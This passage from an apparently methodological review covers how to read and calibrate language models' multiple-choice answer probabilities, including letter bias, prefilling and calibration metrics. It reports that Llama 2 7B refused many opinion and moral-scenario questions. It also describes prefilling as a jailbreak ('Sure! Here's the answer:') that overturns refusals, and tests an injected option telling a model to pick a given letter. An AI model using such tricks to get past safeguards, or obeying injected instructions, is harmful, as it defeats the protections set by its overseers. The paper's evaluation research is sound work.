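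Ok and colleagues then compared PriDe with a low-compute form of order averaging, which multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order and picks the option with the largest product. The table gives averages for benchmarks with at least three options. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters to assign to the correct answer.

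| Correction | Accuracy gap (points) | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions with one fixed wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | | | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and its reversal | 8.2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

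PriDe changed which letters the unstable answers favored but hardly changed how many answers were unstable. Averaging the two orders removed about a third of the flips. However, about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option, usually the one the model had chosen most often across the orders. So a stable answer after averaging is poor evidence that the model knows the answer.

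Reversal also fails to cancel a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones, because it pairs A with D and B with C. It does cancel a steady preference for earlier letters. A full set of rotations cancels both, but it still misses some instability. Among the models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, the flip rate was 38 percent over the four rotations and 47 percent over all orders.

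Flips were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities, and accurate models flipped less. Ok and colleagues also tested three closed OpenAI models, and repeated some prompts unchanged because those models can answer an identical prompt differently. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6 percent of its answers when the order changed and 1.7 percent when it stayed the same. GPT-6 Luna changed 21.0 and 16.8 percent. Without the repeated prompts, most of Luna's changes would have been mistaken for an effect of order.

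### Separating the question from the options

Models can also favor an option for its wording, regardless of the question. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, call a decision choice-sensitive if the options alone contribute more to the top option's lead over the runner-up than the question does. They estimated the options' contribution by deleting the question. Between 20 and 40 percent of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options. The share was 50 to 60 percent when the prompt left the options out and the researchers scored the full text of each one.

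Their remedy is a score called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ):

NPSQ(x) = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

Here x is an option, Q is the question and C is the list of options. The numerator is how much the question raises the option's log-probability, and the denominator is the largest rise possible. The score is 0 if the question makes no difference, 1 if it makes the option certain, and negative if it makes the option less likely. Suppose the question raises the probability of option B from 0.40 to 0.55 and that of option C from 0.05 to 0.25. Option B then scores 0.35 and option C scores 0.54, so NPSQ selects option C although the model would write B.

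To test NPSQ, Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option with an absurd one. When they scored full texts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "Hello, everyone." ranked first on 93 percent of HellaSwag questions by raw probability and on less than 0.2 percent by NPSQ. NPSQ helped less when they scored letters. An instruction to ignore the other options and choose a given letter ranked first on 27 percent of MMLU questions by raw probability and on 10 percent by NPSQ.

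A preference that comes from the options alone can be correct, since some options are implausible whatever the question. On MMLU with letters, the same model's choice-sensitive decisions were right more often than wrong, and NPSQ lowered measured accuracy slightly. The score helps show what the question contributed, but it cannot replace the answer distribution because it is not a probability.

### Adding an option that nobody would choose

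In choice theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is on the list. If B is twice as likely as C, it should stay twice as likely after someone adds an absurd option E.

The principle fails for near-duplicate options, as it should. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a population in which half prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Adding "feline" to the list should split the cat lovers' half between "cat" and "feline". Under strict independence, "dog", "cat" and "feline" would each get a third, even though no one's preference had changed. A fair test of the principle therefore adds an option that is neither correct nor a rewording of another.

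Adding or removing an option can change the relative probabilities of the others. Under the softmax formula, the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on their own logits, but the model computes those logits after reading the whole list. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84 percent to "very important" and 7 percent to "not very important". Removing "not at all important", which had received very little probability, could change those figures to 75 and 15 percent.

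Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with 299,463 calls to Jev, the typed-decision model described earlier. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis code in advance. For each text, they measured the log odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added another label to see how much those log odds changed. They measured the changes on texts where both original labels had a probability of at least 0.05, and separated them from the variation between identical calls.

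Every kind of added label shifted the log odds. For labels that were not paraphrases, the root mean square shift was 0.20 to 0.32, even when the new label received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. A shift of 0.3 lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or raises it to 0.76. On a set of banking questions, the top choice changed in only 5 to 6 percent of all cases, compared with about 1 percent when identical calls were repeated. Among the closer cases used to measure the shift, it changed in 14 to 16 percent.

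The distortion grew with the length of the list and reached about 1.0 with 255 options. Adding a label similar to the wrong rival moved the odds toward the correct label, while padding the list with many unrelated labels moved them away from it. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) found that in Laya, an open typed-decision model, each doubling of the list raised the log odds of the correct option by 0.24 to 2.07. No fixed correction could undo all these effects, because they differ too much in size and direction.

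The problem may be worse for ordinary language models. Rajput and colleagues ran the single-option test on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, reading the probabilities of the label names, and found shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label reduced the shift to below 0.02, but choosing the label with the highest "yes" lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

Researchers should therefore compare answer distributions only when the model saw the same list of options. If one prompt includes "none of these", the other must include it too. An option belongs on both lists even if the model gives it zero probability. A researcher may drop an option from the analysis of both distributions, since rescaling the remaining probabilities keeps their ratios, but this isn't equivalent to asking the question without that option.

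### What cancels when two prompts share an option order

A letter correction is often unnecessary when a researcher compares a question with and without a cue, using the same options in the same order. Dividing by a fixed preference subtracts the same amount from a letter's log-probability in both prompts, so it doesn't affect the change in log odds between any two options. In Example 1, the log odds of B against D fall by 1.19 with or without the correction (from 1.01 to −0.18 in the corrected readings). This applies to both contextual calibration and PriDe, provided that both prompts use the same estimated preference.

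Correcting for letters does affect other measures. D gains 0.20 in raw probability and 0.26 after correction, and the cue changes the corrected answer but not the raw one. Even the log odds of D against all the other options combined rise by 1.35 before correction and 1.39 after. A study that reports flips or changes in probability should therefore correct for letters, or at least have its cues point to each letter equally often.

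Averaging over option orders does not cancel out of the measured change either, because a cue may have a larger effect in some orders than in others. The cleanest procedure is to compute the change in log odds within each order, which removes any fixed letter preference, and then average the changes. NPSQ does not cancel out because it divides each option's change by a different number.

If the cue itself changes the model's preference for a letter, the comparison doesn't remove that change either. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 30B avoided the letter C when it saw only the question, but favored C after five worked examples. A remark that names D could similarly make the model readier to write D, whatever option D says. It's better to estimate the preference without the cue and apply it to both prompts. If the preference were estimated separately for the prompt with the remark, and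 the remark named D in every rotation, PriDe would count the remark's pull toward D as part of the preference, and dividing by it would remove some of the influence under study. The neutral mention of D described earlier can account for the pull of the letter itself.

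## How far to trust the probabilities of instruction-tuned models

Correcting for bias toward certain option letters and positions makes an answer distribution a fairer comparison of the options, but it doesn't show that the distribution describes how the model behaves. The probabilities may not match the model's written answers or its accuracy, and either problem can occur without the other. For example, an instruction-tuned model may put 0.55 on B and then write a reply that chooses C. Or it may put 0.98 on B and choose B, but be right on only 70% of such questions.

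To detect an influence, a researcher needs probabilities that match what the model writes. To judge which answers are correct, the researcher also needs some relation between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

### Agreement with the written answer

When the program samples at temperature 1, label probabilities and written answers can differ in only three ways. The reply can start with some other word, start with a letter that isn't an answer (such as the article "A"), or give one letter and then a different one as the final answer.

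In early chat models, the most probable first token diverged widely from the answer in the full reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six such models on MMLU and on 414 opinion survey questions, with each question in ten option orders. They compared the most probable option label at the first token with the option given in the full reply. To identify the option in the reply, they used a classifier trained on hand-labeled replies, which was 99 percent accurate on held-out replies to the opinion questions.

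On those questions, the two answers differed in 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, the mismatch ranged from 9.0 percent for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4 percent for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's MMLU accuracy was 41.0 percent by its written answers and 34.9 percent by its first tokens. Some replies opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure", and others were refusals. Llama 2 7B declined about half of the opinion questions and every MMLU question in the subject "moral scenarios". First-token scoring still assigned a letter to each of those questions.

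Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between their most probable first label and their written answer for five of the six, but did not remove it. Showing them an example of the format made the mismatch worse for most. When the prompt contained a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the most probable first label for Llama 2 70B was C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the plain instruction. Its written answers were spread much more evenly, so the example had shifted the first label toward C far more than it had shifted the written answers.

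*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, found a mismatch of 56.8 percent on MMLU for Gemma 7B, which usually began its responses by repeating the word "Answer:". Reading a later token helped only slightly. The paper also tested whether PriDe, the letter correction described earlier, could repair the first-token answers. For the two models with a mismatch above 50 percent, the written answers still depended less on the letter of the correct option than the corrected first-token answers did. PriDe did help for Mistral 7B, which had a mismatch of 10.2 percent. A letter correction can help only if the probabilities are read at the position where the model gives its answer.

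Newer models' written answers match their label probabilities much better, at least when the prompt asks plainly for a letter. Yao and colleagues, for example, found a match of at least 98.5 percent, and in their single-question tests the models named a letter and then argued against it in at most 0.2 percent of cases. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, scored the option letters on 240 reading passages with three Qwen3 models. The best-scoring letter matched the written answer whenever the reply contained a readable one.

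The prompt still matters a great deal. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tried four prompts on models released in 2024 and 2025. The instruction-tuned models put an average of 99 percent of their probability on the labels with one prompt, but 36 percent with another that had no instructions and ended with "The correct answer is". Base models put 24 percent on the labels with the first of these prompts and 59 percent with the second. Using the same prompt for both kinds of model can therefore give a poor reading of one of them.

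Guo and colleagues found a case in which recent models fail almost completely. They quoted a multiple-choice question in the prompt, including its closing instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, offering 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as options. In 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token for Qwen3 4B was an answer letter, because the model answered the quoted question before making its forecast. The median combined probability of the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaled to sum to 1, the five probabilities still looked like an ordinary distribution, but across three Qwen3 models the resulting forecasts were no better than chance. Deleting the quoted instruction stopped these models from opening with a letter.

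A sharp first-token distribution can also reflect nothing more than how a model habitually begins a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely less than one in a million. Yet on a set of school math problems, forcing the model to begin with one of the less likely tokens hardly changed how often it reached the right answer.

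### Prefilling the reply

The usual remedy is to prefill the start of the reply so that the next token should be an answer label. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the label probabilities at the next token.

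Prefilling raised measured accuracy in every model. The average gain over 14 tests ranged from 1.8 percentage points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. On SciQ, a science test, Gemma 2 went from 31.8 to 98.3 percent. The model can't have learned science from the prefilled words, so the lower score mostly reflected its tendency not to begin answers with a letter. Telling the model in the prompt to answer only with an option was less reliable. This lowered Ministral's MMLU score from 62.1 to 57.0 percent, while prefilling raised it to 63.9.

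Prefilling also improved calibration in all 16 combinations of model and test that Cappelletti and colleagues examined. They measured calibration with a variant of expected calibration error that puts the same number of answers in each confidence group. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this error fell from 0.206 to 0.129, which still leaves an average gap of about 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

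Prefilling doesn't always work. The share of MMLU questions on which the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a label rose from 9.5 to 99.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 10.7 to 41.2 percent for Phi-4. One possible reason is that the added opening ended in a space, which can cause the tokenizer problem described earlier. Whatever the cause, researchers have to measure the option mass again after prefilling.

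A more basic objection is that the researcher is reading a reply the model might never have begun. Suppose a model would decline to give its view on abortion in half of its replies. If its reply is prefilled with "my answer is", it will probably name an option, and the distribution will describe an opinion that users seldom see. Prefilling began as an attack. People who wanted a model to comply with a forbidden request wrote "Sure! Here's the answer:" at the start of its reply, and the model often continued. Since a prefilled opening can overturn a refusal, it can change the content of a reply as well as its format.

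The evidence for prefilling doesn't fully establish that a model would give the same answer without the prefilled opening. Cappelletti and colleagues compared the accuracy of prefilled and freely written answers, but two sets of answers that are each 70% right could still disagree on as many as 60% of the questions. Yao and colleagues did compare answers one by one, but in their chat format the written answer was the model's own continuation of the prefilled "Answer:". Their comparison therefore shows only that the probabilities predict the rest of a prefilled reply.

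Comparing the probabilities measured after a prefilled opening with replies that have nothing prefilled shows whether prefilling changes the answer. If the two agree, prefilling is only a convenient way to reach the answer; otherwise, the findings apply only to prefilled replies. This check matters even when prompts with and without a cue use the same opening. A cue such as a user's remark might make the model refuse, ask a question or discuss the remark before answering, and the prefilled opening would hide these effects.

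Some researchers restrict the model's output to the labels. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes this method as a way to obtain a probability for every option when an online service returns only the most likely tokens. The method always produces a label, so the output no longer shows whether the model would otherwise have written something else. Müller and colleagues also restricted the output, but first they measured how much probability the labels received under each of their four prompts without the restriction.

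### Calibration and how to measure it

A well-calibrated model is right on 60% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.6. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE) mentioned earlier, the researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n(g) / N) × |accuracy(g) − confidence(g)|

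where n(g) is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. This model is overconfident in every group. The result depends on the group boundaries and on whether the researcher counts only the chosen option or every option, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

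### What instruction tuning does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 stated that further training had worsened the model's calibration. As Müller and colleagues point out, the report did not examine how the distribution of probabilities had changed. Developers have since rarely reported calibration at all. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public documents for nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Researchers who need calibration figures will usually have to produce their own.

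Most studies had tested instruction-tuned models only with the chat template, so the template could in principle have caused the whole problem. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the template from that of instruction tuning. They tested six pairs of models on MMLU, running each base model, its instruction-tuned version without the template, and the same version with it. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

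| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Accuracy with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 74.5% |

On average, instruction tuning added 13.1 points of calibration error and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively, but confidence rose much more. In each family, the larger model had the smaller calibration error after tuning. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 41.9 percent of the questions and had a calibration error of 42.1 points. A model that gave a probability close to 1 to every answer it chose would have a calibration error of about that size.

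*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) shows the same change while accuracy stayed almost constant. Qwen2.5 7B answered 71.8 percent of MMLU questions correctly before instruction tuning and 71.7 percent after it, but its ECE rose from 4.4 to 21.3 points. The entropy of its answer distributions fell from 0.43 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 means that one option has all the probability and 1 means that all options are equally likely.

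These errors depend on both the model and the procedure used to measure them. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Proskurina and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.5 points before instruction tuning and 5.9 after it, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured 6.6 before and 11.8 or 16.7 after. Both studies found that tuning made calibration worse, but a researcher could not assume that either study's figures would hold for a different prompt.

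Asking the models to state their confidence didn't solve the problem in these experiments. Proskurina and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probabilities for three model pairs on three tests. Stated confidence was never better calibrated than answer probabilities, and it was equally well calibrated in only one case. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

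### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options for each MMLU question as the answer, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The average P(True), meaning the probability of "true" when the model judges a proposed answer, was 15.8 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn than for identical answers in the user's. Stated percentages were 18.1 points higher, and ratings on a scale from "very low" to "very high" were 26.8 points higher. For GPT-5.2, the differences on the same three measures were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

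Only one of the four options was correct, so the four confidences should have summed to 100 percent. Averaged over the models, they summed to between 198 and 315 percent in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and to between 135 and 243 percent in the user's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model is more confident in an answer because the answer appears to be its own. But in most cases the researchers had supplied an answer that the model would not have chosen, so the effect must come from the answer's place in the conversation rather than from an earlier choice by the model. Wording may also contribute, because one prompt for a percentage said "your answer" and the other said "the answer".

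Either way, anyone who uses P(True) or stated confidence should put the proposed answer in the user's turn, which reduced the ECE of P(True) by an average of 9.8 points. A researcher comparing two conditions should keep the answer in the same turn in both, because moving it could change the measurement more than the difference under study does.

### When nearly all the probability goes to one letter

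Instruction tuning can polarize a model's probabilities as well as make it overconfident. Müller and colleagues plotted the answer probabilities of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers on four multiple-choice tests, ranging from general knowledge to graduate-level science. In most model families, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto a single label for almost every question. They call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. An overconfident model might still give 0.95 to its good answers and 0.80 to its poor ones, whereas a polarized model gives close to 1 to both.

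The base models' probabilities were harder to interpret in this comparison because it used the prompt on which they assigned only 24 percent of their probability to the labels. The pattern still agrees with what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues found using other prompts.

The Mistral models that Müller and colleagues tested were an exception, but not all Mistral models are. Proskurina and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the ECE of Mistral 7B on MMLU from 1.2 to 22.3 points, the largest increase among their three model pairs. Müller and colleagues tested later Mistral models, so the difference between the two results may come from the models or from the prompts.

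ECE can look good after such a collapse. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to every answer it chooses. On an easy test where it is right 97% of the time, its ECE is 2 points, which looks excellent. On a hard test where it is right half the time, its ECE is 49 points. The probabilities are the same on both tests and don't help anyone find the wrong answers on either. ECE is low on the easy test only because the model's constant confidence happens to be close to its accuracy.

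Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the same weakness and compare ECE with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For example, two models could each be right 70% of the time. The first always gives 0.7. The second gives 0.9 to half of its answers, which are right 90% of the time, and 0.5 to the other half, which are right 50% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.17. The second model has the lower, better score because its probabilities indicate which answers are more likely to be right. A plot of how often each model gives each probability would also show the difference.

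Müller and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, differed in how they spread probability across the labels after the reasoning had finished. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all of it on one label. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread it more widely and were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. The reasoning from gpt-oss and Magistral tended to settle on one option early, while the reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 continued to compare several. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this but could not test it.

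Two details weaken the comparison. First, the DeepSeek-R1 models were Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Second, Magistral seldom finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence saying it would now answer. Its result therefore comes from forced answers, which may differ from those a model gives when it stops by itself.

High label probabilities are also likely after any reasoning, because once a model has written "so the answer must be B", the next letter does little more than repeat the conclusion. The letter's probability reflects how clearly this piece of reasoning ended, but not whether a second attempt would end the same way. Sampling several whole replies can show whether it would. For long answers, Müller and colleagues drew ten replies to each prompt and used the agreement among them as the confidence. Of the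 four methods they tested, only this one gave well-calibrated results. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, and it requires ten full replies per prompt.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model always gives 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, the numbers are misleading, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell which answers are right. The standard measure of how well probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

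In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice tests. They let each model write its reply and read the probability of the answer letter wherever it appeared, which avoids most of the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but the probabilities of the more accurate models still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate.

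More accurate models tended to have higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain when the probability of their answer fell below a threshold, set using only 20 questions with known answers. Abstaining substantially improved scores under rules that subtracted one or two points for each wrong answer.

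Müller and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that after polarization the probabilities no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, and that no later adjustment can restore the lost information. Their calibration plots can't establish this, because they put 0.991 and 0.99999 in the same group and would look the same whether or not the second answer was more likely to be right. Müller and colleagues also argue that differences between logits become mostly noise once the leading option is so far ahead. That is possible, but AUROC would be the natural test, and they chose not to judge the models by it.

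Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that the probabilities of newer models still rank answers to some extent. They examined the default P(True) method of lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating model uncertainty. The method offers the model the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and then reads the probability of the word "True", but three Qwen3 models were about to write a letter or a bracketed label at that point. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most about one in twenty million. The library's score was no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

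Rescaling "True" against "False" at the same position raised the average AUROC to 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA. Prefilling the reply and comparing A with B gave similar averages (0.63 and 0.87). Rescaling therefore made this reading informative even though the two options held very little of the probability, but it had not improved the forecasts of how many readers would answer correctly. Only testing on questions with known answers could show where rescaling helped. Even after rescaling, an AUROC of 0.66 on MMLU means that a wrong answer outranks a right one about a third of the time.

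### Temperature scaling

When a model's probabilities rank answers well but are too high, temperature scaling can lower them. It divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax, as the temperature setting does in sampling. The researcher chooses T using a set of questions with known answers, usually picking the value that gives the correct options the highest average log-probability, and then applies it to new questions of the same kind.

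Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, a distribution of 0.94, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 becomes 0.71, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.07. The first option remains the most probable, but its log odds against the second are halved, from 3.16 to 1.58.

Temperature scaling applies the same constant, T, to every answer, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same probability. If a model gives 0.9999 to every answer and is right 70% of the time, a large enough T lowers every probability to 0.70 and reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but right and wrong answers still have the same probability. A low ECE after temperature scaling is therefore not evidence that the collapse has been repaired.

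Temperature scaling is mostly unnecessary for comparing a model's answers with and without a cue. If both prompts use the same T, scaling divides the logit gap between two options and the cue's effect on that gap by the same factor, so it doesn't change whether the cue flips the model's preference. It does change any shift measured as a difference between probabilities, because the same change in logits moves the probabilities less when the distribution is very sharp. Choosing a separate T for each prompt would be a mistake, because the adjustment could cancel part of the cue's effect or add to it.

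### Checks before using the probabilities

A researcher can run most of these checks in an afternoon on a few hundred questions, using the same model, chat template and prompts as the planned study.

1. Confirm that each label begins with a different token at the position where the reading takes place. Guo and colleagues found that numeric options can share a first token, in which case their first-token probabilities can't distinguish them.
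2. Record the option mass and the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, with and without the cue. Guo and colleagues treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a failure. That is a lenient limit, since half of the probability could still lie elsewhere.
3. Let the model write full replies to about 200 of the questions with nothing prefilled, and compare the options they choose with the most probable labels. Count refusals separately. If the true mismatch rate is 5%, an estimate from 200 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.
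4. Pick several questions on which the distribution is spread out, and sample 100 replies to each at temperature 1. Agreement on the top answer doesn't test the rest of the distribution, and the rest is where a cue may have its effect. For the first distribution in Example 1, about 55 replies should choose B, 25 should choose C, and 10 each should choose A and D, with standard errors of 3 to 5 replies.
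5. Plot the probabilities of the top answers. If nearly all of them exceed 0.99, keep every available digit and work with log odds, because rounding to two decimals would erase most of the differences.
6. If the study will make claims about which answers are right, compute the AUROC and the Brier score on questions with known answers, and look at the calibration plot as well as the ECE.

If the AUROC is near 0.5, the probabilities can't be used to judge whether an answer is correct, but they can still show that a cue influenced the model. A study of influence should not rely on label probabilities if they still disagree with the written answers after changes to the prompt and the opening, and do so at least as often as the cue appears to change the answer. For example, if a cue appears to change 5% of the answers but the label probabilities disagree with 10% of the written answers, the cue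 may have changed only how the replies begin. The researcher should then count that model's written answers instead.

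## Measuring how far an influence moves the distribution

To measure an influence, a researcher asks the model the same question with and without it and compares the two answer distributions. The calculation is short, but most of the work is choosing a baseline prompt without the influence and measuring how far the distribution moves when nothing relevant has changed.

### Choosing the prompts

In Example 1, the user's remark makes the prompt longer, adds a mention of the letter D, and expresses an opinion. To isolate the effect of the opinion, a control prompt should keep the added length and the mention of D but leave out the opinion. The neutral sentence that Yao and colleagues used, "One of the listed options is D", does this fairly well.

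The letter matters because language models tend to repeat words from the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give higher probabilities to tokens that have already appeared, even irrelevant ones. Placing the randomly chosen word "Promotion" before "Greece is located in" raised the logit of "Promotion" as the next word. The paper calls this effect contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as how much adding the context changes a token's log-probability.

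Suppose a neutral mention of D raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.16, and the user's opinion raises it to 0.30. The log odds of D against the other three options together are −2.20 with neither, −1.66 with the neutral mention and −0.85 with the opinion. The mention accounts for 0.54 of the total rise of 1.35, and the opinion for the other 0.81. Successive changes in log odds add up to the total change, which is convenient when a study has several controls.

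The cue should also name each option in turn, in separate prompts. If every cue names D, and D usually starts with a low probability, a cue that only makes the model less certain will also raise D's probability. With all four versions, the researcher can compare D's probability when the cue names D with its probability when the same cue names A, B or C. The prompts being compared then match in length and in wording apart from the letter, and preferences for particular letters largely average out.

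Researchers testing a hosted model should alternate the control and cued prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent 189 online model services a short prompt every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting changes in the first token's log-probabilities. Models hosted by Fireworks showed about 2.2 likely changes per model per year. A researcher who ran all the control prompts one week and all the cued prompts the next could mistake such a change for an effect of the cue.

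### Measures of the shift

Let p be the distribution without the cue and p′ the distribution with it. The change in the log odds of D against B is

ln[p′(D) / p′(B)] − ln[p(D) / p(B)]

In Example 1 this is ln(0.30/0.50) − ln(0.10/0.55), or 1.19. We can compare D with all the other options together by replacing p(B) with 1 − p(D) and p′(B) with 1 − p′(D). That gives ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.10/0.90), or 1.35, so the odds of D became 3.9 times as high. Both values are in nats because the logarithm is natural. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) includes a table for converting log odds to probabilities. Between two options, log odds of 0 correspond to 50% each, 1 to 73% against 27%, and 2 to 88% against 12%.

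Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TVD = ½ Σ |p′(i) − p(i)|

For Example 1, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.20) = 0.20, so a fifth of the probability moved between options.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights each option's change in log-probability by its new probability:

KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(i) × ln[p′(i) / p(i)]

It is not symmetric. In Example 1 it is 0.18 nats from p′ to p and 0.15 from p to p′, so a study has to state the direction. It is also infinite if an option goes from zero to any positive probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m:

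JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p′ ‖ m)

With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used it alongside TVD to compare the answers models gave alone with those they gave in a group.

| Measure | Example 1 | What it leaves out | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds of D against B | +1.19 | Every option except D and B | To see how close the cue came to overturning the answer |
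| Log odds of D against the rest | +1.35 | Which options lost probability | To measure the pull toward the option a cue names |
| TVD | 0.20 | Direction, and large relative changes in tiny probabilities | To see how much of the model's behavior changes |
| KL divergence | 0.18 nats | Direction | To give weight to an option that was nearly impossible becoming likely |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.06 bits | Direction | To compare counted answers when some counts are zero |

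The log odds of D against B miss most of the change in Example 1, because D gained mainly at the expense of C. D's log odds against C rose by 1.83. TVD includes every option, but it can stay small even when an unlikely option becomes many times more likely. If a cue raises an option from 0.0001 to 0.01, TVD is only about 0.01, although the option's log odds against the rest have risen by 4.6.

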